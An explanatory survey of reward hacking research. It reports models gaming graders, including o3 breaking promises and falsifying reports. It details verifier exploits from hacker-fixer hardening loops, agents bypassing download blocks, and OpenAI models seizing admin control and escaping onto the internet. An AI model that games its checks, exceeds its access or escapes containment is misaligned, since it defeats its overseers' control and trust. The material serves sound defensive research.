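Højmark and colleagues, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this second kind of agent. They define reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A model that aims to help its users and one that aims to please its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want, so the researchers gave models false beliefs under which the two would behave differently.

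Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. One copy's documents described graders who reward one style of code and users who prefer another, and the other copy's documents swapped the two styles. If the model follows its grader, the two copies should write code in different styles, each matching the grader's supposed preference. The documents had to include both preferences because, in earlier trials that described only one party's preference, models generalized it to everyone else.

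The researchers first checked the method on three models, each trained to please a different party: graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. They then applied the method to four copies of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The later copies sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with another party's. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

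In another experiment, the model had to choose between honesty and finishing its task. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but the task required that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
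| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. Reinforcement learning had therefore made o3's honesty depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded, rather than simply making it more dishonest. An error in what the grader rewards would thus do more harm late in training than early. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

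This is evidence against reading Turner's argument as a prediction that trained models won't come to pursue reward, but it comes from one training run of one model, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways, although that is less likely to explain why the effect grew during training.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit their tests. On one question of coding style, the grader's supposed preference shifted the answers of the original gpt-oss-120b by an average of 33 percentage points, and those of the version that had learned to cheat by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 2 and 15 points. Both models had learned the same exploit, but only gpt-oss-120b became strongly sensitive to its grader. Kimi may have learned the exploit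 without being much motivated by graders' preferences, as Turner's argument allows. But the invented documents described OpenAI's graders, which may have less influence on a model from another developer.

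## Is there any imperfect reward that cannot be exploited?

If a reward offered no exploits at all, the agent's ability and motives would not matter. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* examines when that is possible. It compares two rewards, such as a proxy and the true reward, on a given set of policies in a given environment. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average returns of a policy π under the two rewards. The rewards are hackable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

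J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two rewards are hackable over a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the return under one reward and lower it under the other. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable. Ties don't count, so an unhackable proxy can give equal returns to two policies that differ in true return.

A proxy that gives every policy the same return is unhackable, but an agent can't learn anything from it. A proxy that ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does is also unhackable, and is as good as the true reward for choosing policies. The belief-based reward ranks policies this way if its model is exact. Designers would like a reward between these extremes, one that is simpler because it leaves out some details but never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies.

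### A house with two rooms

Suppose a robot can clean a kitchen and a bedroom. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, but the proxy is 1 for a clean kitchen and 0 for a clean bedroom, perhaps because only the kitchen has a camera.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean neither room | 0 | 0 |
| Clean only the bedroom | 0 | 1 |
| Clean only the kitchen | 1 | 1 |
| Clean both rooms | 1 | 2 |

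Among these four policies, whenever one has a higher proxy return than another, its true return is at least as high.

Once the robot can act randomly, the proxy and true returns can rank two policies in opposite orders. A policy that cleans the kitchen with probability 0.6 and never cleans another room has a proxy return and a true return of 0.6. A policy that always cleans the bedroom and cleans the kitchen with probability 0.5 has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 1.5. The first policy's proxy return is higher by 0.1, but its true return is lower by 0.9.

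### Why chance creates reversals

An agent's return depends on its policy only through how often it takes each action in each state. If F(s,a) is that visit count, with later visits discounted where the task calls for it, then

J(π) = Σ R(s,a) F(s,a)

so the return is linear in the visit counts. In the house, the counts that matter are the probability x of cleaning the kitchen and the probability y of cleaning the bedroom. Every policy is a point in a square, with the four fixed policies at its corners. The true return is x + y and the proxy return is x.

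From any point inside the square, the robot can raise x by 0.1 and lower y by 0.2, which raises the proxy return by 0.1 and lowers the true return by 0.1. On a drawing of the square, policies with equal true returns lie along diagonal lines, and policies with equal proxy returns lie along vertical lines. Where a diagonal crosses a vertical, the two lines divide the surrounding area into four wedges. In two of these wedges, which together cover a quarter of all directions, one return rises while the other falls.

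A better proxy narrows the wedges but doesn't eliminate them. If the proxy gave 0.9 for the bedroom, the two rewards would disagree in only 1.7% of directions. They agree in every direction only if the proxy gives both rooms the same positive reward. But on the four fixed policies, any proxy works as long as neither room has a negative reward.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proves more generally that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies alike or one of them gives every policy the same return. The result assumes that the set of policies contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small adjustment to its action probabilities.

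The proof starts with any two policies that have equal returns under one reward. Because returns are linear in visit counts, the difference between the two policies' visit counts can be shrunk and reproduced inside the open set, which gives two neighbouring policies that also tie. Around those neighbours, the lines of equal return under the two rewards must coincide, since otherwise the rewards would rank some policies in a wedge between the lines in opposite orders. The neighbours therefore tie under the other reward too and, by linearity, so do the original policies. If two rewards are unhackable and have exactly the same ties, they must rank all policies the same way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* later derived both this result and its own result about transition models from a single theorem about returns.

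The theorem still applies when the agent is restricted to nearly deterministic policies. Suppose the robot must either clean or skip each room at least 99% of the time. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the bedroom 99% of the time has a higher proxy return than cleaning the bedroom every time and the kitchen 99.5% of the time, but its true return is slightly lower, by 0.005.

### When the agent has only finitely many policies

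Imperfect rewards that cannot be exploited do exist, however, for a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a finite environment. The paper proves that for any true reward on such a set, there is another reward that is unhackable, ranks the policies differently, and does not give them all the same return.

One way to find an imperfect reward that cannot be exploited is to change the true reward gradually into its opposite and stop when a preference between two policies first becomes a tie. A preference has to become a tie before it can reverse, so none has reversed at that point. In the two-room house, lowering the bedroom's reward from 1 to 0 makes cleaning both rooms tie with cleaning only the kitchen. If it were lowered further, cleaning only the kitchen would rank higher.

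In 2026, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrected the theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. Suppose the only available policies clean the kitchen with probability 0, 0.5 or 1 and never touch the bedroom. Their ranking then depends only on whether the kitchen's reward is positive, negative or zero. Any second reward must rank the policies the same way, rank them in reverse or give them all the same return. The original statement also failed for every set of two policies, because two points always lie on a line. The 2026 paper calls the correction minor, since most sets of three or more policies meet the condition.

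The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but a designer's simplification may not be one. The 2022 paper illustrates this with a house of three rooms worth 1 each. A proxy that omits one room is unhackable on the fixed policies, but a proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic, worth 1, above cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2. Rounding can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values each at 1 is unhackable. If the last room is worth 3 instead, the same proxy ranks the two less valuable rooms, worth 2.5 together, above the most valuable one. Designers need to know roughly what the true reward is to tell these cases apart.

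### How the two causes produce reversals

When only part of the goal is observed, the reward leaves out terms, as with the missing bedroom camera. If the robot's policies are deterministic and the visible rooms are all worth the same, the proxy can't be hacked as long as the hidden rooms together are worth no more than one visible room. If the robot can randomize its actions, omitting even one room that matters makes the proxy hackable.

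A complicated system allows more policies. In the earlier camera example, doing nothing had proxy and true returns of 0, and cleaning had proxy and true returns of 7, so the rewards agreed on those two policies. Covering the camera adds a third policy with a proxy return of 10 and a true return of 0. The proxy reward now ranks covering the camera above cleaning, while the true reward ranks it below, so the rewards are hackable even though the reward program has not changed. Adding policies can create reversals like this one but never removes existing ones.

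The causes also reinforce each other. In the two-room house, a camera system that shows half the rooms is safe on the fixed policies. In a house with two visible rooms and two hidden ones, cleaning one visible room earns more proxy reward than cleaning both hidden rooms, but it is worth half as much. The designers see the same share of the goal in both houses, but the larger house gives the robot more combinations of rooms to choose from.

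*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* concludes from the open-set theorem that a reward for a narrow task will almost certainly be hackable if it is a proxy for everything people value. The paper recommends using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment. Other options are to limit which policies the agent can adopt or how strongly training optimises.

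### How often does optimisation reach a reversal?

A proxy is hackable if some change in the robot's behavior raises the proxy return but lowers the true return, however small the loss. With a proxy of 1 for the kitchen and 0.9 for the bedroom, such a change can lower the true return by at most 0.1. With the kitchen-only proxy, the loss can be almost 1.

The definition is also symmetric, so it counts behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return. The researchers' example is a dishwashing agent that solves climate change. This behaviour makes the rewards hackable, even though an agent optimising for clean dishes is very unlikely to find it. The researchers concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and suggest that later versions could ignore small reversals or weight each one by the chance that training encounters it.

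Even a hackable proxy can have the right optimal policy. A reward of 1 for cleaning the kitchen and 0.1 for cleaning the bedroom is a poor measure of a clean house, but a robot that fully optimises it cleans both rooms. If the bedroom instead earns nothing and 0.1 is subtracted for the effort of cleaning each room, the net rewards are 0.9 and −0.1, and the best policy changes to cleaning only the kitchen. A robot that starts by cleaning each room half the time would first improve, as it learned to clean the kitchen, and then get worse as it gradually stopped cleaning the bedroom.

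Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this rise and fall occurs. They built small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random worlds of up to 512 states. In each, they drew two rewards at random, treated one as the true reward and mixed them in different proportions to make proxies. They optimised each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true return rose and then fell.

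Two randomly drawn rewards rarely rank all policies the same way, so most of these pairs must have been hackable. Yet in about four-fifths of cases, stronger optimisation never produced that fall. The figure is a poor guide to the rate in real tasks, because designers don't choose proxies at random and these small worlds contained no programming errors to exploit. It also counts drops of any size. Karwowski and colleagues explain the drops geometrically, much as in the house example. When the angle between the two rewards passes a threshold, the proxy's best policy switches to a different corner of the set of possible visit counts.

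### Judging a proxy against a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that unhackability is too demanding to be useful, and that a definition of reward hacking should also exclude rewards that were never sensible proxies. For example, optimising the exact opposite of the true reward produces terrible behaviour, but few people would call that reward hacking.

Their definition relies on a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward is a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the traffic task, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys in normal driving, but this correlation breaks down when a car blocks the ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do.

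This suggests keeping the new policy close to the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the distance by the chi-squared divergence, χ². For each thing the new policy does, take how many times more often it does it than the base policy, subtract 1, and average the results over the new policy's behaviour. If σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy, they prove that

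(gain in true reward)/σ ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy reward)/σ̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Suppose the base policy in the two-room house cleans each room half the time, independently. The correlation between the kitchen-only proxy and the true reward is then about 0.71. If the robot always cleans the kitchen and still cleans the bedroom half the time, each outcome it produces is twice as likely as under the base policy, so χ² is 1. The formula's lower bound on the gain in true reward is 0.29, and the actual gain is 0.5. If the robot always cleans the kitchen and never the bedroom, χ² is 3, the lower bound falls to −0.22 and the actual gain is 0. Both policies have a proxy return of 1, but subtracting the penalty that the theorem recommends leaves 0.65 for the first policy and 0.39 for the second.

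The guarantee doesn't cover policies that do something the base policy never does. If the base policy always cleaned the bedroom and cleaned the kitchen half the time, the proxy would correlate perfectly with the true reward, but a robot that cleaned only the kitchen would lower the true return from 1.5 to 1. This matters in complicated systems, where an exploit may be something no ordinary policy would do.

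### What the penalty achieved

Chatbot developers already use a related penalty, the KL divergence, which compares how likely the two policies are to take each action in a given state. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often the policies reach each state and take each action there, because small changes in action can accumulate. In the insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time is similar to the base policy at every step, but eventually moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

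They tested both penalties in five environments. The chatbot test used a large reward model as the true reward and a small one as the proxy. The tomato task was a version of the one with the bucket. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
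|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, optimising the proxy did worse than the base policy every time. Optimising with the chi-squared penalty beat the base policy every time, but it closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward in the insulin task and only about 11% in the pandemic task. These figures use the best penalty strength for each environment, which the researchers found by measuring true reward, so a designer who lacks the true reward can't find it the same way.

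Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out a weakness in the guarantee. Many true rewards could have the same correlation with a given proxy, and Laidlaw and colleagues' method, ORPO, can do very badly on some of them. Liu and colleagues calculate the worst such reward for each policy and train the agent to do as well as possible against it. Their formula also gives a sharper guarantee. For the robot that always cleans the kitchen and keeps cleaning the bedroom half the time, it gives a gain of 0.5, which is exactly right.

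The next table compares the methods on a scale where the base policy scores 0. The worst-case columns leave out behaviour that the base policy never shows.

| Environment | ORPO, true reward | Worst-case training, true reward | ORPO, worst case | Worst-case training, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
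| Chatbot | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Worst-case training lowered the true reward in the traffic and chatbot tasks in exchange for protection against rewards that might never apply. In the pandemic task, ORPO scored below the base policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Liu and colleagues also found that the ORPO policy for traffic still did things that the base policy never did. They attribute this to too little training of the neural network that estimates the divergence. Training the network for longer reduced this behaviour and raised ORPO's pandemic score to 1.2.

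A penalty for diverging from the base policy also depends on the base policy being good. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, used weaker base policies, some of them copied from a few demonstrations, and found that none of the divergence penalties they tried worked well enough. Their alternative, which corrects the proxy reward using simulated human preferences between the trained policy's behaviour and the base policy's, outperformed the penalties. They prove that the repaired reward is unhackable once the trained policy stops changing, but only under strong assumptions, including error-free preferences, and only for the set containing the trained and base policies. The repaired reward could still rank other policies in the wrong order.

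## What happens when flaws are repaired one at a time?

Almost any proxy reward ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. An engineer could reply that this hardly matters, because a team can fix each exploit as it turns up until those that remain are too minor or too hard to find to affect training.

Many repairs have worked. A boundary around the play area stopped the hide-and-seek players from escaping endlessly, and a change at the edge of the map stopped the *StarCraft* agents from handing their units to another program. In the Maco-RL project, a lenient grader contributed to repeated collapses in reward on a set of office tasks. After Zhang and colleagues strengthened the checks, shortened the sessions and gave zero reward for malformed commands, training stayed stable from step 170 to step 270.

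Repairing one flaw helps less when a task has several. The virtual display task, for example, had three separate exploits. If an attempt has an independent 50% chance of finding each one, it finds at least one 87.5% of the time. Repairing one exploit lowers that to 75%, repairing two lowers it to 50%, and repairing all three lowers it to zero. The success of one-at-a-time repair therefore depends on whether a team can keep finding the next exploit without blocking honest work.

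### One model attacks and another repairs

Zeng and colleagues, whose audit found exploits in 22% of terminal tasks, automated both the search for exploits and their repair. Their system first separates the verifier from the agent, so that the agent can't replace the verifier's tools. It runs the task's reference solution once and uses the files that change to list the expected outputs. When an agent finishes a task, the system copies only the listed files into a fresh sandbox and runs the verifier there.

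A loop then looks for the flaws that remain. Each round has three stages:

- Attack: a model called the hacker gets up to three attempts to earn full reward without doing the task. It can read the verifier's code but can't change it. Another model judges whether a success was really an exploit.
- Repair: a model called the fixer changes the verifier, the agent's sandbox or the list of files that cross between them.
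- Validation: a reviewing model rejects repairs that weaken or hide the tests, the system checks that a stored collection of honest solutions still passes, and a new agent has to solve the task from the instructions alone.

If a repair fails validation, the fixer learns why and tries again. If it passes, the hacker attacks the repaired version. The loop runs for at most 15 rounds and usually stops earlier if all three attacks in a round fail.

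One task was to fix a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library. The system at first copied the whole project folder, so the hacker could submit its own tests in place of the real ones. After the fixer allowed only one file to be copied, the hacker disabled the NumPy function that the verifier used to compare results. The fixer wrote a separate comparison function, and the hacker overwrote it. In later attacks, the hacker invented answers for the test cases, skipped tests and ended the run early, and the fixer made another repair after each one. Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the loop, then attacked the final verifier three times while able to see the verifier's code, and failed each time. It succeeded in all three attacks on a version that the fixer had repaired only once, after seeing a batch of attacks.

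### What the hardening figures support

GPT-5.6-Luna, a relatively weak model, attacked and repaired 102 Terminal Bench tasks. Zeng and colleagues then gave stronger models three attempts at each task. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

| What Opus 5 tried to do | Original verifier | After separation | After the repair loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
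| Exploit the verifier | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Exploit it, given a list of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Exploit it, given its code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

The fall from 69.9% to 12.1% is the best evidence for the engineer's reply. A weaker model removed most of the exploits that a stronger one could find without help. The remaining successes were in 18 of the 102 tasks, where Opus 5 succeeded in about two attempts out of three. Hardening therefore left most tasks safe from this kind of attack but a minority easy to exploit. An agent in training would attempt those tasks many more than three times.

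The fall from 99.3% to 63.1% measures how many flaws remain, including any that an agent wouldn't find unaided. When it could see the verifier's code, Opus 5 exploited 73 of the 102 tasks at least once. The gap between 12.1% and 63.1% is roughly the protection gained by keeping that code secret. Amodei and colleagues suggested the related defence of training agents so that they can't understand how their reward works. But secrecy can fail, as when GPT-5.6 Sol used its early submissions to uncover a task's hidden tests.

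After separation, the list of known exploits hindered Opus 5 by steering it towards tricks that no longer worked. A team that tested its repairs only against exploits it already knew would see the 5.2% and miss most of the remaining risk.

The honest solve rate fell by 1.9 points, or about six attempts out of 306, which could easily be chance. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro also changed by no more than two points. This suggests that the repaired tasks are still solvable, at least with the approaches these models use, but it doesn't show that the verifiers accept every correct solution.

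Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without separation, attacks using the list of known exploits succeeded 82.0% of the time instead of 5.2%. When the hacker couldn't read the verifier's code during the loop, attacks by Opus 5 with access to that code afterwards succeeded 91.2% of the time. Without any validation of repairs, Opus 5's attacks succeeded 57.5% of the time, slightly less often than with the full method, but honest attempts succeeded only 71.2% of the time because some of the fixer's repairs had made the tasks harder to pass.

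The gains shrank as the loop continued. The hacker's success rate with the code in view fell from 96.1% to 76.8% in the first two rounds, but only from 67.0% to 63.1% in the last five. Hardening a task cost an estimated $1.45 in model use, so cost was not the obstacle. The loop can repair only the flaws its hacker finds, and Zeng and colleagues caution that a round without a successful attack does not guarantee security.

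Luna could both solve and exploit all 102 of these tasks, so the rates don't show how common flaws are in general. Zeng and colleagues leave training on the repaired environments to future work, so their results show that deliberate attacks succeed less often, but not yet that agents trained on these tasks learn to cheat less.

### Harder cases

The method worked less well on SETA, a set of automatically generated terminal tasks. On 155 of these, Opus 5's hacking success rate fell from 90.1% to 35.1% without help, and from 98.9% to 74.2% when it could see the code. Honest solve rates also fell, by 5 points for Opus 5 and 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many SETA verifiers accepted fabricated reports or files that contained little more than the expected markers. Separation can't fix such weak checks, because the false evidence is in the files the agent is supposed to submit.

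In KernelBench, agents write code that should run faster on a graphics card than a reference program. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version of the loop that lowered the success rate of publicly known exploits from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, but only from 50% to 39% on Terminal Bench. The researchers checked the KernelBench repairs only against the reference solution, and the fixer blocked a legitimate way of loading code along with the exploits.

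The attackers in the final test couldn't read the verifier, which can make exploits harder to find. In one case, the reward was the reference program's running time divided by the agent's, so a hacker slowed down the reference program and achieved a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Hackers that could read the code used this exploit twice, but none of 49 attacks without the code found it.

The later study by Zeng and colleagues tested 53 KernelBench tasks with and without access to the code. After hardening, Opus 5 never succeeded without the code but succeeded 81.1% of the time with it. A rate of zero can therefore mean that the exploits are hard to guess, even when there are many.

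In one of these tasks, the agent had to speed up the calculation of averages. The hacker first overwrote the stored correct answers with zeros and returned zeros. Over the next four rounds, it read the stored answers, altered the reference program, returned correct results for the accuracy check but zeros during the speed test, and calculated the result once and reused it. The fixer blocked all five attacks, and three further attacks failed.

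Opus 5 then found another exploit. It moved the calculation to the computer's ordinary processor, while the verifier timed only work on the graphics card. Zeng and colleagues had added the verifier's timing tool to stop submitted code from tampering with the clock. The tool fixed that flaw in a complicated system, but it gave the verifier only a partial view of the goal.

### What Qwen's agents did after each repair

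The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes new exploits that appeared while Alibaba's Qwen team was training an agent to fix real software projects. The developers already knew that an agent could recover the official fix from a project's later history, so they had removed the stored branches, tags and links to the online copy.

As the agent became more capable, it learned to get the fix in other ways, either by reconnecting the project to GitHub, which hosted it, or by downloading the history with general-purpose tools. The team couldn't cut off the internet entirely, because agents need it to install software and read documentation. Instead, the team blocked any command that contained both a link to the project and a word associated with downloading, such as "git" or "curl", and told the agent that the action was prohibited.

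The agent learned to retrieve the answers when there was no block. With the block, the team's manual inspection found reward hacking "effectively eliminated", and the agent learned to work longer, going from an average of 50 turns per task to 130. This is good evidence that the block stopped a growing exploit, but weaker evidence that no other exploit remained, since a rule that matches particular links can't catch a copy on another website. According to Rogero, agents with restricted access to GitHub have looked for such copies.

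Developers at Xiaomi had less trouble with the same leak in project histories. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports no reward hacking after they adopted the standard fix. Their agents may have had less access to the internet or been less persistent. The result could also depend on how they checked. In one experiment with another model, they counted attempts at this exploit by searching for keywords, which would miss an agent that used different commands.

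The Qwen team returned to the problem in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), after cleaning the project histories and turning off the network for tasks that didn't need it. Agents still searched the history in 21.11% of attempts, but these attempts passed the tests slightly less often than average. Agents retrieved a solution from somewhere else in only 4.32% of attempts, but these passed 72.34% of the time, compared with 59.99% overall. These figures suggest that the repairs stopped the old exploit from helping agents pass but left a newer one in place. They are only correlations, though, and an agent may search the history mostly when it is stuck on a hard task.

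The team then added a monitor that checked everything the agent did against a list of known cheating patterns and reduced the reward when it found a match. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent searched new attempts for tricks the monitor had missed and added them to the list. The table gives average results on three versions of SWE-bench. The total is the sum of the two rows above it.

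| Result of an attempt | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no cheating flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, cheating flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests, total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

A developer who looked only at total success would have chosen the model that cheated. Training with the monitor raised honest success by about 20 points, as measured by the monitor.

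That count has a serious weakness, because the same monitor shaped the training and scored the result. Any exploit it missed appears in the first row as honest work. Rogero also warns that penalising detected exploits during training can teach a model to hide them.

From this work and three other case studies, the Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as agents improve, so developers have to keep improving the verifier along with the agent. Their results show fixed defences going out of date, but not that every fixed reward must fail, which would be hard to establish from a few training projects at one company. Their success with a continually updated monitor also partly supports the engineer's reply, provided the repairs never stop.

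### More sensors and different sensors

Amodei and colleagues suggested several defences that don't depend on knowing the exploit beforehand. One is a cap on reward, though a cap can't make cleaning score higher than covering the camera. Another is to combine several rewards, which could come from different physical devices that measure the same thing.

Adding sensors addresses partially observed goals directly, but it helps only to the extent that the agent can't defeat all the sensors at once. In the camera example, covering the camera earned 10 and cleaning earned 7. Suppose the office has five cameras, and the robot earns reward only when none of them shows a mess. Covering all five takes one step each and earns 6, which is less than cleaning earns. But if the robot can turn off the lights, it can darken every picture in one step and earn 10 again without cleaning.

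A different kind of sensor can help more than another of the same kind. For web design tasks, the Qwen team compared an interactive automatic judge with ones that looked at code and screenshots. The interactive judge planned clicks and other actions on the finished page, carried them out in a real browser and scored what happened. Agents trained on the other judges learned to raise their scores by writing ever longer code. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and scores on new tasks were higher.

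The interactive judge needs a planner, a browser and a scoring model, any of which can fail. Because it plans all its actions in advance, it can't follow up on anything odd it finds. An agent could also neglect whatever the plan tends to leave out.

The Qwen team had more trouble with an evaluator agent for large programs written from scratch. The agent could inspect and run the whole program, so it could check much more than a fixed set of tests could. But it sometimes fixed bugs in the program before grading it, or made excuses for failed tests. After the team revised its instructions several times, the agent picked the best of up to four programs 67.4% of the time, as judged by the original projects' tests. Adding more rules lowered this to 59.6%.

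### Several rewards and a reward that looks for exploits

Different rewards can also cover different parts of a goal. In the benchmark *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a task to speed up a program gives a reward only if the program's results are correct and it runs faster than a set threshold. Without the correctness check, a program could earn the reward by quickly returning nothing. But the hacker in KernelBench defeated a similar pair of checks by behaving well during one and cheating during the other. Combining rewards reduces the blind spots of each, but also creates new ways to exploit how they fit together.

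Another option is to average several learned reward models. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares this with its own method, which resembles another proposal from 2016, a reward that actively searches for ways the agent might fool it.

The method begins by pitting two models against each other. A hacker model learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection, and an auditor learns to recognise the hacker's exploits. The auditor reads the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score, which can contain information that is missing from the score. In a test on 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits with similar scores, the auditor's average confidence that a response was genuine was 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploits.

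Beigi and colleagues then trained a new model and multiplied each reward by a power of the auditor's confidence. When the power is 2, a response with confidence 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with confidence 0.21 keeps 4%. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | One reward model | Average of several | With the auditor |
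|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 49.8% | 36.4% |
| Length of summaries, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 219 | 157 |
| Programs that game their tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 40.6% | 18.4% |
| Programs that pass hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.5% | 38.4% |

Averaging reward models helped, but most of the rise in test gaming remained. Reward models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, and Beigi and colleagues say these shared biases weaken a related method that relies on disagreement between models. Amodei and colleagues had warned that some bad behaviours might score well on all the rewards at once.

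The auditor did better on every measure, but the trained model still gamed its tests almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning. Beigi and colleagues also tried something closer to an ordinary repair, retraining the reward model on the hacker's exploits. With that method, 32.3% of programs gamed their tests.

Both methods mainly address errors in an evaluator's judgement. If the evaluator sees only part of what the agent did, the methods help only when the reward model has detected something that its score doesn't reflect. When the customer support agent skipped the eligibility check, its final message stayed the same, so the reward model's activations would stay the same too.

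The auditor is also a new part that can fail. Auditors trained only on sycophancy or on long answers were barely better than chance at recognising test gaming. The method requires access to the reward model's internals, and the auditor stops learning once the main training begins, so it could miss exploits that appear later.

Amodei and colleagues thought that a reward-checking agent would have to be more powerful than the agent it checks. Luna's results suggest that this requirement is too strict, because a weaker model that could read the verifier's code found many flaws that a stronger model would have exploited. But the advantage is limited, since Opus 5 still succeeded in most attempts once it could read the code too.

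### Formal verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Amodei and colleagues suggested it, along with testing, for parts of the system that assign reward. It addresses reward hacking caused by complicated systems. A proof that a scoring program never writes outside its own memory would rule out the buffer overflow in their opening example.

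The Qwen team points out that, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it has a given property of behaviour, such as always returning the right answer. This rules out a universal checker, but not a proof about a particular program. A designer could require the agent to write a proof along with its code, and have a small program check the proof.

Proofs don't help when the goal is only partially observed, because someone still has to write the specification. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to say that the output contains the same items as the input. For goals such as a clean office or a helpful answer, nobody knows how to write a complete specification.

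A proof also holds only under its assumptions about the rest of the system. In the Astropy task, the hacker disabled a NumPy function that the verifier called. If a proof about the verifier's code had assumed that this function worked, the proof would have remained valid but would not have prevented the exploit.

### Isolating the agent from its reward

Isolation also addresses complicated systems, and it has stronger evidence than the other remedies. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, isolation alone lowered Opus 5's success rate with known exploits from 95.4% to 18.3%. *Multi-step SWE* also runs its verifiers in a separate sandbox, on a copy of the agent's files.

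Isolation protects the program that computes the reward, but the agent still supplies the evidence that the program uses. The cleaning robot could work in a different building from the computer that scores it and still cover the camera. In KernelBench, the verifier can't be completely isolated from the agent's code because it has to run the code to time it.

The list of files that cross the boundary can also cause failures. If it is too long, the agent can send tampered tools to the verifier, and if it is too short, honest work fails. In a task that required writing an image classifier, the fixer shortened the list to block an exploit. All 11 stored solutions still passed, but a new agent's honest solution failed because it needed one more file. Validation caught the mistake, and the fixer added the file.

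The boundary that confines an agent can also have flaws. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models spent more than two months during training exploiting an internal software management system, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI discovered this when the system crashed in early July 2026. It withdrew the models' access, patched the flaws they had used and continued training. Within days, the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and began attacking Hugging Face.
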